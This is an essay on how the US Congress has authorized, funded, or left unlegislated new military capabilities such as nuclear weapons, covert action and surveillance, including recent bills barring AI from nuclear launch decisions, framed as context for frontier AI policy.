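# How Congress Authorized, or Failed to Authorize, New Military Capabilities, and What That Implies for Frontier AI

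## What Congress can authorize, fund, forbid or only be told

Since the 1940s the United States has added nuclear weapons, electronic surveillance, armed drones and offensive cyber operations to its means of fighting and spying. Congress wrote laws for some of these, let others run for years on legal opinions from within the executive branch, and allowed presidents to fit others into laws passed for other purposes. It now faces the same choice about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Comparing these cases requires some legal terms, because saying that Congress "approved" a capability can mean several things.

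### Two sets of powers

Under Article I of the Constitution, Congress may declare war, raise and support armies, provide and maintain a navy, and make rules for governing both. Nobody may draw money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it. Article II makes the president commander in chief, with almost no detail about what the title includes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, the 1952 Supreme Court case that still frames most disputes over these powers, that Congress cannot take command away from the president, but "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command."

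In *Cyberattacks and the Constitution*, Matthew Waxman finds a strong consensus among the founders that only Congress should take the country from peace to war, though the president could repel sudden attacks. Thomas Jefferson acted on that view in 1801. Ruhl (2026) recounts in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* that after the ruler of Tripoli declared war, Jefferson sent a squadron to protect American shipping but held that he had no authority to go further without Congress.

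Later presidents have claimed far more. Congress has not declared war since the Second World War (PBS, 2026). In a 2020 speech that Waxman quotes, the Defense Department's general counsel gave the modern executive position that the president may use the armed forces to serve important national interests, with force if need be, so long as the operation's expected nature, scope and duration stay below "war" in the constitutional sense. Jack Goldsmith told a House committee in 2021 that this position covers air strikes, cruise missiles, cyberattacks and special operations raids almost anywhere a president would plausibly want them (*Written Statement of Jack Goldsmith*).

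### Four acts that pass for approval

Congress can do four things about a weapon, and only one of them is to permit its use. The cruise missile is a useful example because it is an ordinary weapon that the armed forces have fired for decades.

Congress pays for the missile through an appropriation, a law that provides money and is separate from permission to act. The word "authorize" is confusing here because when Congress "authorizes" missiles in the yearly defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), it gives permission to buy them, not to fire them.

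Congress also creates the force that holds the missile. It established the Navy by statute and sets the number of sailors. These decisions matter because the oversight rules that apply to a capability often depend on which organization gets it.

Congress permits a particular use through a statutory authorization, a law that lets the executive do a specified thing. In authorizing war, Congress usually specifies an enemy and leaves the choice of weapons to the president. In 2002 it authorized him to use the armed forces as he thought necessary against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq." The text did not mention missiles, but the Navy fired cruise missiles at Baghdad the following March. Explicit legislative approval is a stricter kind of permission, in which both houses permit a named capability or use by recorded vote before it begins.

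Notification, finally, is a duty to tell committees about an activity. It gives them no power to stop it.

The April 2018 strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites show that these four acts are separate. Congress had paid for the missiles and the Navy but had never voted to permit an attack on the Syrian government. Justice Department lawyers concluded, in an opinion dated May 31, 2018, that the president needed no such vote, so the most Congress could expect was a report. Goldsmith thinks this pattern explains much of how Congress lost control, because it supplied a force of two million and an array of weapons "with few real restrictions on their use."

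Congress can pass a prohibition, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each house. According to PolitiFact, Congress has never overridden a veto of a war powers resolution. Congress has more power over funding, because an appropriation expires unless both houses renew it, so a majority in either house can block the renewal. Goldsmith credits funding conditions with forcing presidents to change their missions in Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia in 1993. But a president can fire missiles already aboard a ship without a new appropriation.

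### Why silence leaves the president in the middle

During the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The steel companies sued and won. In a concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential power by what Congress had done about the subject.

The president's power is greatest when Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized an act, because he has his own authority plus everything Congress can delegate. His power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, because he can rely only on his own constitutional powers minus any power Congress has over the matter. When Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, he is in a "zone of twilight," where both branches may hold the power or it may be unclear which one does.

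Truman lost because his power was at its "lowest ebb". Congress had already set procedures for taking over private property, and he had used none of them. The Supreme Court had applied the same logic much earlier. Goldsmith notes that in 1804 it upheld limits Congress had set on which ships the Navy could seize during an undeclared naval war with France.

When Congress is silent, a president who acts has neither the support of an authorization nor the burden of a prohibition. Jackson wrote that "inertia, indifference or quiescence" in Congress may in practice invite presidents to act alone, and that the outcome would then depend more on events than on legal theory. New capabilities tend to start in this position, since Congress is unlikely to have legislated about a weapon before anyone built it. Karen Sokol's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities*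 (2025) connects congressional action and inaction to both the level of scrutiny that a court applies and the historical practice that judges consult when they interpret the Constitution. Because practice counts, a decade of tolerated use helps a president more than a single year.

Jackson wrote that Congress, through its power to make rules for the forces, may "to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions." Congress can plainly refuse to buy a missile, but a law telling commanders when they could fire one would meet a constitutional objection, and nobody knows exactly where the line is. Jackson also said he would give the president the widest latitude when force is "turned against the outside world" and far less when the president turns it inward, so a program that touches Americans at home starts from a weaker legal position than a strike abroad.

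### The War Powers Resolution and its clock

After Vietnam, Congress passed the *War Powers Resolution* (1973) over Richard Nixon's veto to try to make presidents end military operations that it had not approved. A president who sends armed forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, without a declaration of war must report to the leaders of both houses within 48 hours. The report must cover the circumstances, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration. Sixty days after he files that report, or should have filed it, he must end the operation unless Congress has declared war, specifically authorized the operation, extended the deadline by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. He can take up to thirty more days if the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

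Section 8(a) bars anyone from inferring authority for hostilities from an appropriation, or from any other law, unless that law specifically authorizes the hostilities and states that Congress intends it to. Practice has been looser. In Goldsmith's account, presidents stretched the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (2001 AUMF), which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, to cover groups that did not exist when it became law, and Congress as a body later approved this through appropriations and other support.

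The scheme's weak point is the word "hostilities," which Congress left undefined. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains that the House committee that drafted the resolution meant the word to include confrontations in which no one had fired a shot but armed conflict was a clear and present danger. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser offered a narrower working definition, in which American units are actively exchanging fire with opposing units. Later administrations used narrow readings to keep bombing past the sixty-day deadline, in Libya in 2011 and against alleged drug boats in 2025. Executive branch lawyers also treat the sixty days as recognition that the president may fight for that long on his own. But Congress wrote in section 8(d) that the resolution gives him no authority he did not already have, and the Congressional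 Research Service reads the period mainly as time for Congress to decide whether to authorize the operation.

The war with Iran tested all of this in 2026, when the United States attacked on February 28 without authorization. On May 1, when the sixty days ran out, President Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" with a ceasefire on April 7. By the time he wrote, according to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026), the Navy was blockading Iranian ports and had fired on and seized an Iranian vessel. His claim is therefore hard to accept even under the executive branch's own definition of hostilities as exchanges of fire.

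In June both houses passed a concurrent resolution against the war, a measure that does not go to the president for signature. It was the first to clear both chambers under the 1973 law, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling makes its legal force doubtful, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Senator Tim Kaine, who had organized the votes, told reporters in July that he was turning to the appropriations process, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September the Senate rejected a further measure 49 to 50 (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*, 2026).

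### Covert action and the military exemption

The War Powers Resolution applies only to the armed forces. Congress rejected Senator Thomas Eagleton's proposal to cover paramilitary forces that worked for the government, so the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) comes under a separate set of rules. Robert Chesney (2012) traces the history of those rules in *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*.

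Congress created the CIA in 1947 and ended the list of its duties with "such other functions and duties" as the National Security Council might direct. The Truman administration read that clause as permission for covert action, meaning secret activity whose sponsor is to stay unacknowledged, and by December it had ordered psychological operations against the Soviet Union. Presidents built a major capability on this open-ended clause. Congress went along with this for years and later passed laws that took covert action for granted, which ended the argument over whether the clause allowed it.

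Congress began requiring notice of covert action in 1974, after a congressman revealed that the Nixon administration had spent millions to keep Salvador Allende from winning the presidency of Chile. Under the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, the CIA could spend no money on covert action unless the president found in writing that the operation was important to national security and certain committees received timely notice. Chesney points out that any serious proposal would meet so vague a standard. But the written finding did stop presidents from denying knowledge when an operation went wrong. Notice also gave Congress some power even without a veto, because once members learned of a covert program in Angola, they cut off its funding.

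Congress adopted the present definition of covert action in 1991, after the Iran-Contra scandal. It covers government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad when the government does not intend its role to be apparent or publicly acknowledged. Congress exempted several categories, including intelligence collection and "traditional military activities," but did not define the latter in the statute, and the dispute over its meaning took place in committee reports. The Senate Intelligence Committee first wrote that a military operation the government never acknowledged could not qualify as a traditional military activity. The Pentagon objected, President George H. W. Bush vetoed the 1990 bill (mostly over other provisions), and the negotiators settled on a wider test.

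Under that test, an unacknowledged operation is exempt if military personnel command it and carry it out and open hostilities are under way or anticipated. "Anticipated" means the president or the secretary of defense has approved both the operation and planning for the hostilities. Chesney considers this much less restrictive than it sounds, since the armed forces routinely plan for wars that will probably never happen. The House Intelligence Committee complained in 2009 that the Defense Department was applying a related label where there was only the "slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation." Congress later adjusted the exemption for cyber operations.

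Lawyers call the military side of this divide Title 10 and the intelligence side Title 50, after the parts of the United States Code that govern them. The label determines who in Congress hears about an operation. Covert action findings go to the intelligence committees, the armed services committees oversee the military, and reports under the War Powers Resolution go to the two foreign affairs committees. Navy SEALs under military commanders carried out the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, but the CIA director, Leon Panetta, called it a "title 50" operation that he had commanded.

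Chesney calls this blending convergence and argues that it weakens both sets of rules, because they depend on telling the two kinds of activity apart. Some of the riskiest missions, including unacknowledged killings in countries that have not consented, may then fall outside any duty to notify. Congress has contributed to the gap. In 2003 the Senate Intelligence Committee tried to extend its oversight to certain clandestine military operations, but the Pentagon defeated the attempt with help from both armed services committees. The military still had some supervision, because Robert Gates, as defense secretary, refused to allow lethal action without first going to the president. That was his own policy, and Chesney wanted Congress to write it into law.

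### Who settles the argument

The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch, usually settles doubts about whether a new use of force is lawful. A favorable opinion lets officials proceed without a vote or a court ruling. The office's lawyers also rely on its earlier opinions. Goldsmith, who once headed the office, wrote a 2004 opinion on sending marines to Haiti that his successors cited to justify later operations. By his account, the only limit in these opinions is that a president may need Congress's approval for "prolonged and substantial military engagements," typically ones that expose American personnel to significant risk over a substantial period. Using a weapon whose operators are far from danger easily stays within that limit, so the theory gives presidents more freedom as weapons become more remote.

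The Office of Legal Counsel does not always give presidents what they want. In 1980 its lawyers accepted that Congress may impose the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit. In 2011 the Obama administration continued operations in Libya past that limit, against the office's view.

Judges could overrule all of this but rarely try. A plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete personal injury, and individual members of Congress almost certainly lack it under the Supreme Court's decision in *Raines v. Byrd*. Judges also tend to regard disputes about war as political questions for the elected branches. The Congressional Research Service (2017) records that Representative Tom Campbell sued unsuccessfully over the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. The steel companies in *Youngstown* could show an injury more easily because they had lost control of their mills, but a missile strike abroad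 seldom causes a comparable injury to anyone with access to an American court. Speakers at a session summarized in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026) agreed that service members would have the strongest claim to standing.

The June resolution on Iran may have slightly improved the odds that a court will rule on the war. Some federal courts have suggested they could be more willing to rule if Congress formally disagreed with the president, according to Lawfare. In Jackson's terms, the resolution also gives a judge a reason to move the president's power out of the "zone of twilight" and toward its "lowest ebb." NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, sued in September 2026 to have the war declared unconstitutional (Hurowitz 2026, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*).

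## Nuclear weapons: custody set by law, launch authority left to the president (1942 to 2026)

Congress legislated on nuclear weapons sooner than on surveillance, drones or cyber operations. Within a year of Hiroshima it had decided who would own the uranium, who would build the bombs and who would keep them. But it has never passed a law on who may order their use, which presidents have decided by directive since August 1945.

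### Money without an explanation

The Army took over the atomic bomb program in 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project. When President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, he said the United States had spent two billion dollars on the work. Congress had appropriated the money, but most members did not know what it was for. The Army drew on broad headings in the War Department's budget, such as "expediting production," that could cover almost any factory.

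By early 1944 the atomic bomb project needed so much money that its managers wanted help from members of Congress. On February 18 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, the civilian who directed wartime research, explained the bomb to Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders in the House, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. In June the administration briefed four senators: the party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and two senior appropriators, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. These seven members helped get the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. By then the Army was building huge plants for the project at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington.

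Truman had been one of the uninformed members. In 1943 he chaired a Senate committee that investigated waste in war production. When it began asking about Hanford, Stimson asked him to leave the plant alone, and he agreed. He got his full briefing on April 25, 1945, thirteen days after he became president. That spring Representative Albert Engel of Michigan pressed the War Department for an explanation, and the department took him and a few other House appropriators on a tour of Oak Ridge.

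Congress's power over funding was close to worthless here, because members who do not know that a program exists cannot vote to end it.

Congress had no part in the decision to use the bomb, and Truman had less than people usually assume. According to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a historical primer from President and the Bomb, Stimson approved the strike plan on July 25, 1945, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote the order. Truman had agreed informally but signed nothing. Britain was the only outside party with a formal say, because the United States had promised in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 not to use the bomb against a third party without British consent. Members of Congress learned of that promise only in 1947.

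Truman took control of the use of atomic bombs after Nagasaki. On August 10, 1945, Groves reported that another bomb could be ready to drop in about a week, and Marshall replied that nobody was to release it "without express authority from the President." Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. The rule that only a president may order a nuclear attack dates from that exchange, and no statute established it.

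### The Army's bill and McMahon's bill

After the war, Congress had to decide what to do with the plants, the laboratories and the bombs. The Army wanted to keep them and helped draft the May-Johnson bill, named after Representative Andrew Jackson May and Senator Edwin Johnson. Many Manhattan Project scientists organized against the bill because they objected to military control and to its limits on research. Arms Control Today's *Civilian Control Of Nuclear Weapons* describes how they found an ally in Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who proposed a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Groves accidentally helped McMahon by refusing to give Congress classified information about the bomb, which showed members how the Army might treat them if it kept control.

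Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, considers the description of May-Johnson as a "military" bill not entirely accurate. McMahon described it that way anyway, and in a national radio broadcast in March 1946 he warned of a "militaristic oligarchy."

Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan restored some of the armed forces' influence in the final text by securing a Military Liaison Committee, which the civilian commissioners had to consult on any matter the committee considered related to military uses. If the committee objected to a decision, it could go to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, and either could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final. According to Arms Control Today, the committee soon dominated the commissioners' deliberations on weapons policy.

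Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on August 1. It made the commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could produce enough for a bomb, and it banned private ownership of either. Congress acknowledged in the first section that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society and that the law would need revision from time to time. It wanted to be "currently informed" so that it could make those revisions.

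Congress wrote far less about weapons. One clause let the president, "from time to time," direct the commission to give the military fissionable material or finished bombs "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense." People often cite this clause as the statutory basis for the president's launch authority. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* treats that as a mistake, because the clause governs who physically holds the weapons, not who may order an attack. The phrase "such use as he deems necessary" gives some support to the launch-authority reading, since a president who may hand over a bomb for any use he thinks necessary presumably has a say in that use. But the clause names no enemy and no war, and it would not count as an authorization under section 8(a) of the War Powers Resolution.

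### Why holding the bomb controlled its use

The armed forces did not hold the bombs, so they could not use one until the president directed the commission to release it and the commission's civilian staff handed it over. An officer acting on his own would have had to take the weapon from a civilian agency by force.

In the early bombs, the fissile core, which produces the nuclear explosion, was separate from the casing and the conventional explosives, so the commission could let the military train with the casing while keeping the core itself. At first the commission would not share even the casings. Wellerstein notes that officers needed a special clearance, with a full FBI investigation, to look at one.

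Civilian custody reduced military readiness. In 1947 the country had fissile material for thirteen bombs, but none was close to usable, and Wellerstein estimates that it would have needed at least weeks to mount an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. While the stockpile was that small and took that long to prepare, little was lost by leaving it with civilians.

### A launch rule made by memo

For three years after the war, nobody wrote down who could order an atomic attack. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, asked the National Security Council to settle the question. He thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff might act on their own, or that the decision might belong to the president or someone else in the government. The State Department answered that the matter had never officially come before it.

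The council replied that September with a paper, NSC-30, that left the decision to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required." President and the Bomb identifies this as apparently the first formal statement of the rule that the president decides. A memo that Truman approved in September 1952 set out the chain of command from the president to the secretary of defense, who would pass on the order but could not veto it.

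Officials later claimed a stronger legal basis for the rule than it had. In November 1950, when Truman alarmed allies by appearing to consider the bomb for Korea, the White House said that "by law" only the president could authorize its use, though no such law existed. Defenders of the rule now usually rely on the Constitution's commander in chief clause, and Arms Control Today says that the president's authority to order nuclear use has never been in dispute. Royall's question makes that hard to accept for the 1940s, when the secretary of the Army did not know the answer. The constitutional argument explains why a president could claim the decision, since the military answers to him, but it leaves open whether Congress could add a condition. In Justice Jackson's terms, the president's power over transfers was at its greatest, because Congress had expressly granted it, while his power to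 launch first lay in the "zone of twilight."

### From nine bombs to sixteen thousand

Truman resisted giving the military custody of nuclear weapons. He said in 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb, and he refused most of the military's requests for access. He began to relent in June 1950, two weeks before the Korean War, when he let the armed forces have 90 bomb assemblies without cores for training. In April 1951 he ordered the commission to send nine complete weapons to Guam. Wellerstein writes that he did this without consulting the commission first, and that its chairman, Gordon Dean, agonized in a memo over whether he could legally comply. Dean complied, and the military held usable nuclear weapons for the first time.

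Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953 with about 1,000 weapons, all but a few dozen of them in civilian hands. That summer he agreed to give the Defense Department the cores for the assemblies it already had. By 1955 he was approving regular shipments overseas, though the commission kept control of hydrogen bombs above 600 kilotons. In 1956 he agreed that in a defense emergency the whole stockpile should pass to the military automatically, even if commanders had declared the emergency on their own. By 1959 he had given the military full control of every weapon it had dispersed, including the largest. When he left office in 1961, the armed forces held about 16,000 of the stockpile's some 18,000 weapons.

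Congress did not vote on any of these steps, and the 1946 clause did not require it to. The clause let the president direct transfers "from time to time," which sounds like occasional decisions about particular weapons, but Eisenhower relied on the same words for a standing arrangement covering thousands of weapons. When Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, it left the custody passage substantially unchanged.

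Wellerstein finds no single decision behind the change. The Soviet bomb test in 1949 made presidents worry more about speed, and later commissioners cared less about civilian custody than the first chairman, David Lilienthal, who had fought for it. Engineers also began sealing the core inside the weapon, which left no separate part for civilians to keep. Wellerstein points out, however, that designers could have kept the parts separate if civilian custody had been the priority. In 1956 the commission itself said it no longer needed to insist on civilian custody. Lyndon Johnson finished the process in 1967 by ordering that all completed weapons go to the Pentagon automatically.

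### The committee that knew more than the rest of Congress

Congress had a powerful committee in this period, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the 1946 Act created with nine members from each house. Unlike other joint committees, it could report bills to both chambers, so one small group controlled nearly all nuclear legislation. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed," and in 1954 Congress put the Defense Department under the same duty. From the 1950s the committee also wrote the laws that authorized the commission's spending. It used that power to enlarge the program at least as readily as to restrain it. In the late 1950s it pushed for more plutonium and got a $145 million production reactor at Hanford.

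James Ramey, the committee's staff director, described problems with the duty to inform in 1960 (Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*). The committee had told the Defense Department that it expected to hear about pending matters, but the department reported only what it considered "significant," and only after it had made a final decision. So the committee was learning of some arrangements too late to affect them.

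The sharpest case concerned American warheads on missiles that allies owned. In 1958, when Congress loosened the rules on nuclear cooperation with allies and gave itself a period to review each agreement, officials repeatedly assured the committee that American forces would keep custody of the warheads. The administration then adopted a "two key" system for the Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, in which an American officer and an allied officer each held a launch key. Ramey said this left the warheads under joint custody at most. Nobody officially told the committee about the system until it asked. The department kept the system classified as secret even while it let newspaper correspondents photograph it at a base in England.

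After reports in February 1960 that Eisenhower wanted to share weapons more widely, the committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, said Congress had a right to assume that the president would not do so unless he asked it to change the law. Representative Chet Holifield made a broader complaint on the House floor that month, blaming a "gradual step-by-step surrender" to the military for the loss of civilian control, although he admitted that new technology had made the old procedures obsolete.

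The committee had more success with a technical fix. Late in 1960 Holifield led a group of members to NATO bases, with the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew among their advisers. They found allied aircraft standing ready with American bombs, guarded by a single American sentry, and urged the new Kennedy administration to put locks on the weapons. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons in NATO Europe. The bombs could not be detonated without a code from higher authority, so the locks provided some of the control that civilian custody once had. Peter Feaver, a political scientist cited in Arms Control Today, describes this as a move from custody to "assurance" that the weapons would work only on the president's order. But Kennedy required the locks by directive, so Congress would have had no vote if a later president had removed them.

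Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. Critics had complained for years that its members both promoted nuclear energy and oversaw it, and Congress had already broken up the Atomic Energy Commission for much the same reason. The armed services committees, which already oversaw the rest of the military, took over oversight of nuclear weapons.

### Permission in advance

Eisenhower also gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, a practice called predelegation. In 1956 he gave this permission for air defense, and in May 1957 he signed a broader authorization for senior commanders to use nuclear weapons when an attack left no time to get a decision from the president. Officials spent two more years writing the detailed instructions.

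Few people knew besides the commanders concerned and a small number of senior officials. Ten days after John Kennedy's inauguration, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had to warn him that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote in his 2017 memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that the commander in the Pacific had passed the permission down to some of his own subordinates.

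During the 1964 campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, said that the NATO commander already had some authority to use nuclear weapons. That September, Johnson told an audience in Seattle that only the president would decide whether to release them, even though a revised form of Eisenhower's predelegation instructions remained in force. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, published the first documents on predelegation in 1998 and the instructions themselves in 2001, more than forty years after Eisenhower signed the authorization.

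Predelegation was formally consistent with the rule of 1945, because a commander who fired under the instructions would have acted on authority the president had given in advance. President and the Bomb says the policy kept presidential control as a "legal construct" while giving the military more freedom. Later presidents narrowed the permissions. Congress had no formal role in granting or narrowing them.

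### Bills to require a vote before first use

Attempts to give Congress a say in launching nuclear weapons have focused on first use, meaning a nuclear attack on an enemy that has not used nuclear weapons. In 1972, while the Senate was debating its war powers bill, Senator William Fulbright offered an amendment to forbid first use without Congress's approval. The Senate rejected it by a wide margin, and the law that passed the next year does not mention nuclear weapons.

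In March 1976 a House subcommittee chaired by Clement Zablocki, a principal author of the War Powers Resolution, held four days of hearings titled *First Use of Nuclear Weapons: Preserving Responsible Control*. Members heard how a launch order would be transmitted and considered whether someone besides the president should have to agree to it. No law resulted. In 1984 Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, argued in *Foreign Policy* that first use without Congress's consent was already unlawful, and he proposed that a small committee of congressional leaders give or refuse consent. His plan would have allowed a quick decision, but it conflicted with the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against letting part of Congress exercise legislative power by itself.

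The next hearing came on November 14, 2017, when many Democrats doubted President Trump's judgment on North Korea. Senator Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said that neither his committee nor its House counterpart had looked at the subject since 1976. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, testified that officers must refuse an illegal order and that he would have said he was not ready to proceed if he had received one. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, thought the president could replace a commander or a defense secretary who refused.

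Feaver, also a witness, distinguished two situations. When the military wakes the president because an attack is under way, he has minutes to decide, which is too little time for Congress to vote. A vote is at least possible when the president wakes the military because he wants to strike.

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had already written a bill along these lines. Their Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, introduced in 2016 and again in later Congresses, would bar the president from a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike in the declaration. It defines first use as an attack made without the president determining that the enemy has first launched a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally. Neither house has passed it.

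Supporters argue that the Constitution requires Congress's approval to start a nuclear exchange. Even the executive branch concedes that a large enough operation needs that approval, and few acts, if any, qualify more clearly. Supporters also point out that one person can now make an irreversible decision that nobody else can legally veto.

Opponents worry most about the effect on allies. The United States has long kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first if an enemy overran an ally with conventional forces, and an adversary might doubt that threat if it depended on a vote. A debate would also warn the target. Even if intelligence showed that an enemy was about to launch, the Markey-Lieu bill would require a declaration of war, because its exception applies only once the enemy has fired. Some opponents add that Congress would be intruding on the president's command of the military,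 and Jackson himself did not define how far Congress may do so.

The objection about an imminent launch points to a defect in the text. Drafters could fix it with a wider exception, but that would give the president more room to claim one. Critics less often mention a second gap. The president alone determines whether the enemy has launched, so the vote requirement would not stop him from acting on a false alarm. American warning systems produced several false alarms in 1979 and 1980. The bill would address Feaver's second situation, in which the president wants to strike unprompted, and would give an officer in Kehler's position a clear statute to cite when refusing.

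Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a lighter check after the 2017 hearing. The secretary of defense would have to certify that a first-use order was authentic, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal. This could be done in minutes and would not reveal the attack in advance, but the president can fire either official at will.

### AI and the launch decision

Congress has found it easier to agree that a machine should not make the decision to launch. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In April 2023 Markey and Lieu, with Representatives Don Beyer and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have barred federal spending on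 any launch by an autonomous system not under meaningful human control. Congress did not enact it.

The NDAA for fiscal 2025, signed in December 2024, contains a milder provision. It declares a policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The provision sets out what Congress wants from the Defense Department but attaches no penalty or funding condition.

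The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would prohibit any use of AI or autonomous technology for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The provision is part of a longer set of rules on military AI that came mostly from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican majority accepted that text into its base draft.

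A ban on the decision also narrows a loophole that predelegation suggests. A president could order a system to launch if certain sensors reported certain things, and lawyers could then argue that he had made the decision in advance, as Eisenhower's lawyers did when he predelegated authority to commanders. The committee's wording would make that defense much weaker, because the machine would still decide when to launch.

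The ban does not cover the steps leading up to a launch decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on June 2, would also have prohibited AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the committee left that out. Under the launch ban, AI could still help choose targets and sort the warning data used to judge whether an attack is under way. A president who relied on a mistaken AI warning would still be making the launch decision himself. The ban's narrowness probably helps explain its support from both parties, since it takes no power away from the president, whereas a first-use law would.

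The ban depends on a bill that has stalled over other matters. The committee approved the draft 18 to 9 (The Washington Times, 2026). On July 14 a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed 50 to 46, ten votes short (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Democrats blocked the motion to protest the war with Iran, and most House Democrats opposed the House's separate version for the same reason, though it passed 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

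On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step toward combining the defense bill with a stopgap spending measure before government funding ran out on December 11. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that negotiators might release a text within days. Until then, nobody outside the talks could tell whether the bill still included the ban on AI launch decisions.

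## Surveillance: secret programs, then statutes that expire (1945 to 2026)

Congress took much longer to legislate on surveillance than on the atomic bomb, and it passed no law on wiretapping for foreign intelligence until 1978. For three decades the agencies that intercepted Americans' messages relied on secrecy and on private assurances from cabinet officers. Since 2001 Congress has passed several surveillance laws, usually after a program had already begun. Many of these laws have a sunset, a date on which a legal authority expires unless Congress renews it. The most important of these authorities expired on June 12, 2026, without renewal by Congress, but the surveillance continued.

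### Telegrams for the asking

During the Second World War, military censors read the international telegrams that entered and left the United States. In August 1945 the Army asked the three companies that carried most of them, RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union International, to keep handing over copies in peacetime. Company lawyers warned that this would break the Communications Act of 1934, which barred carriers from disclosing messages without authority. The executives agreed anyway but wanted protection. In 1947 James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, told them that President Truman's administration approved and would not prosecute them, but he could not speak for the next administration.

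Officials did consider asking for a law. James Bamford's history of the National Security Agency (NSA), *The Puzzle Palace* (1982), describes a 1948 proposal to amend the Communications Act of 1934, which the Senate Judiciary Committee supported in closed session. Its backers dropped it because a debate on the Senate floor would have exposed the reason for it.

Truman created the NSA in 1952 by a classified memorandum, with no act of Congress, and it took over the telegram collection known as Project SHAMROCK. By the early 1970s its analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month. They also searched international traffic for names that other agencies supplied, including those of more than 1,600 Americans between 1967 and 1973. Senator Frank Church of Idaho was one of them, according to documents declassified in 2013.

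Church led the committee that uncovered all this. The Senate created it in January 1975, after *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans inside the United States. The defense secretary ended SHAMROCK that May, and in November Church described it publicly over the Ford administration's objections. The committee's final report, in 1976, also covered the CIA's opening of more than 200,000 letters and the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. The report partly blamed Congress, which had never defined what the agencies could do inside the country and had failed to discover the abuses.

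Secrecy had shut most members of Congress out of the Manhattan Project in the same way. The government could build a bomb with its own money and contractors, but to read telegrams it needed private companies to supply them, and those companies' customers could sue.

### What the 1978 law covered

In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on security grounds. It left open what rules applied to foreign powers and their agents, and suggested that Congress might write separate standards for security cases. Congress wrote such standards for foreign intelligence in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which passed the Senate 95 to 1.

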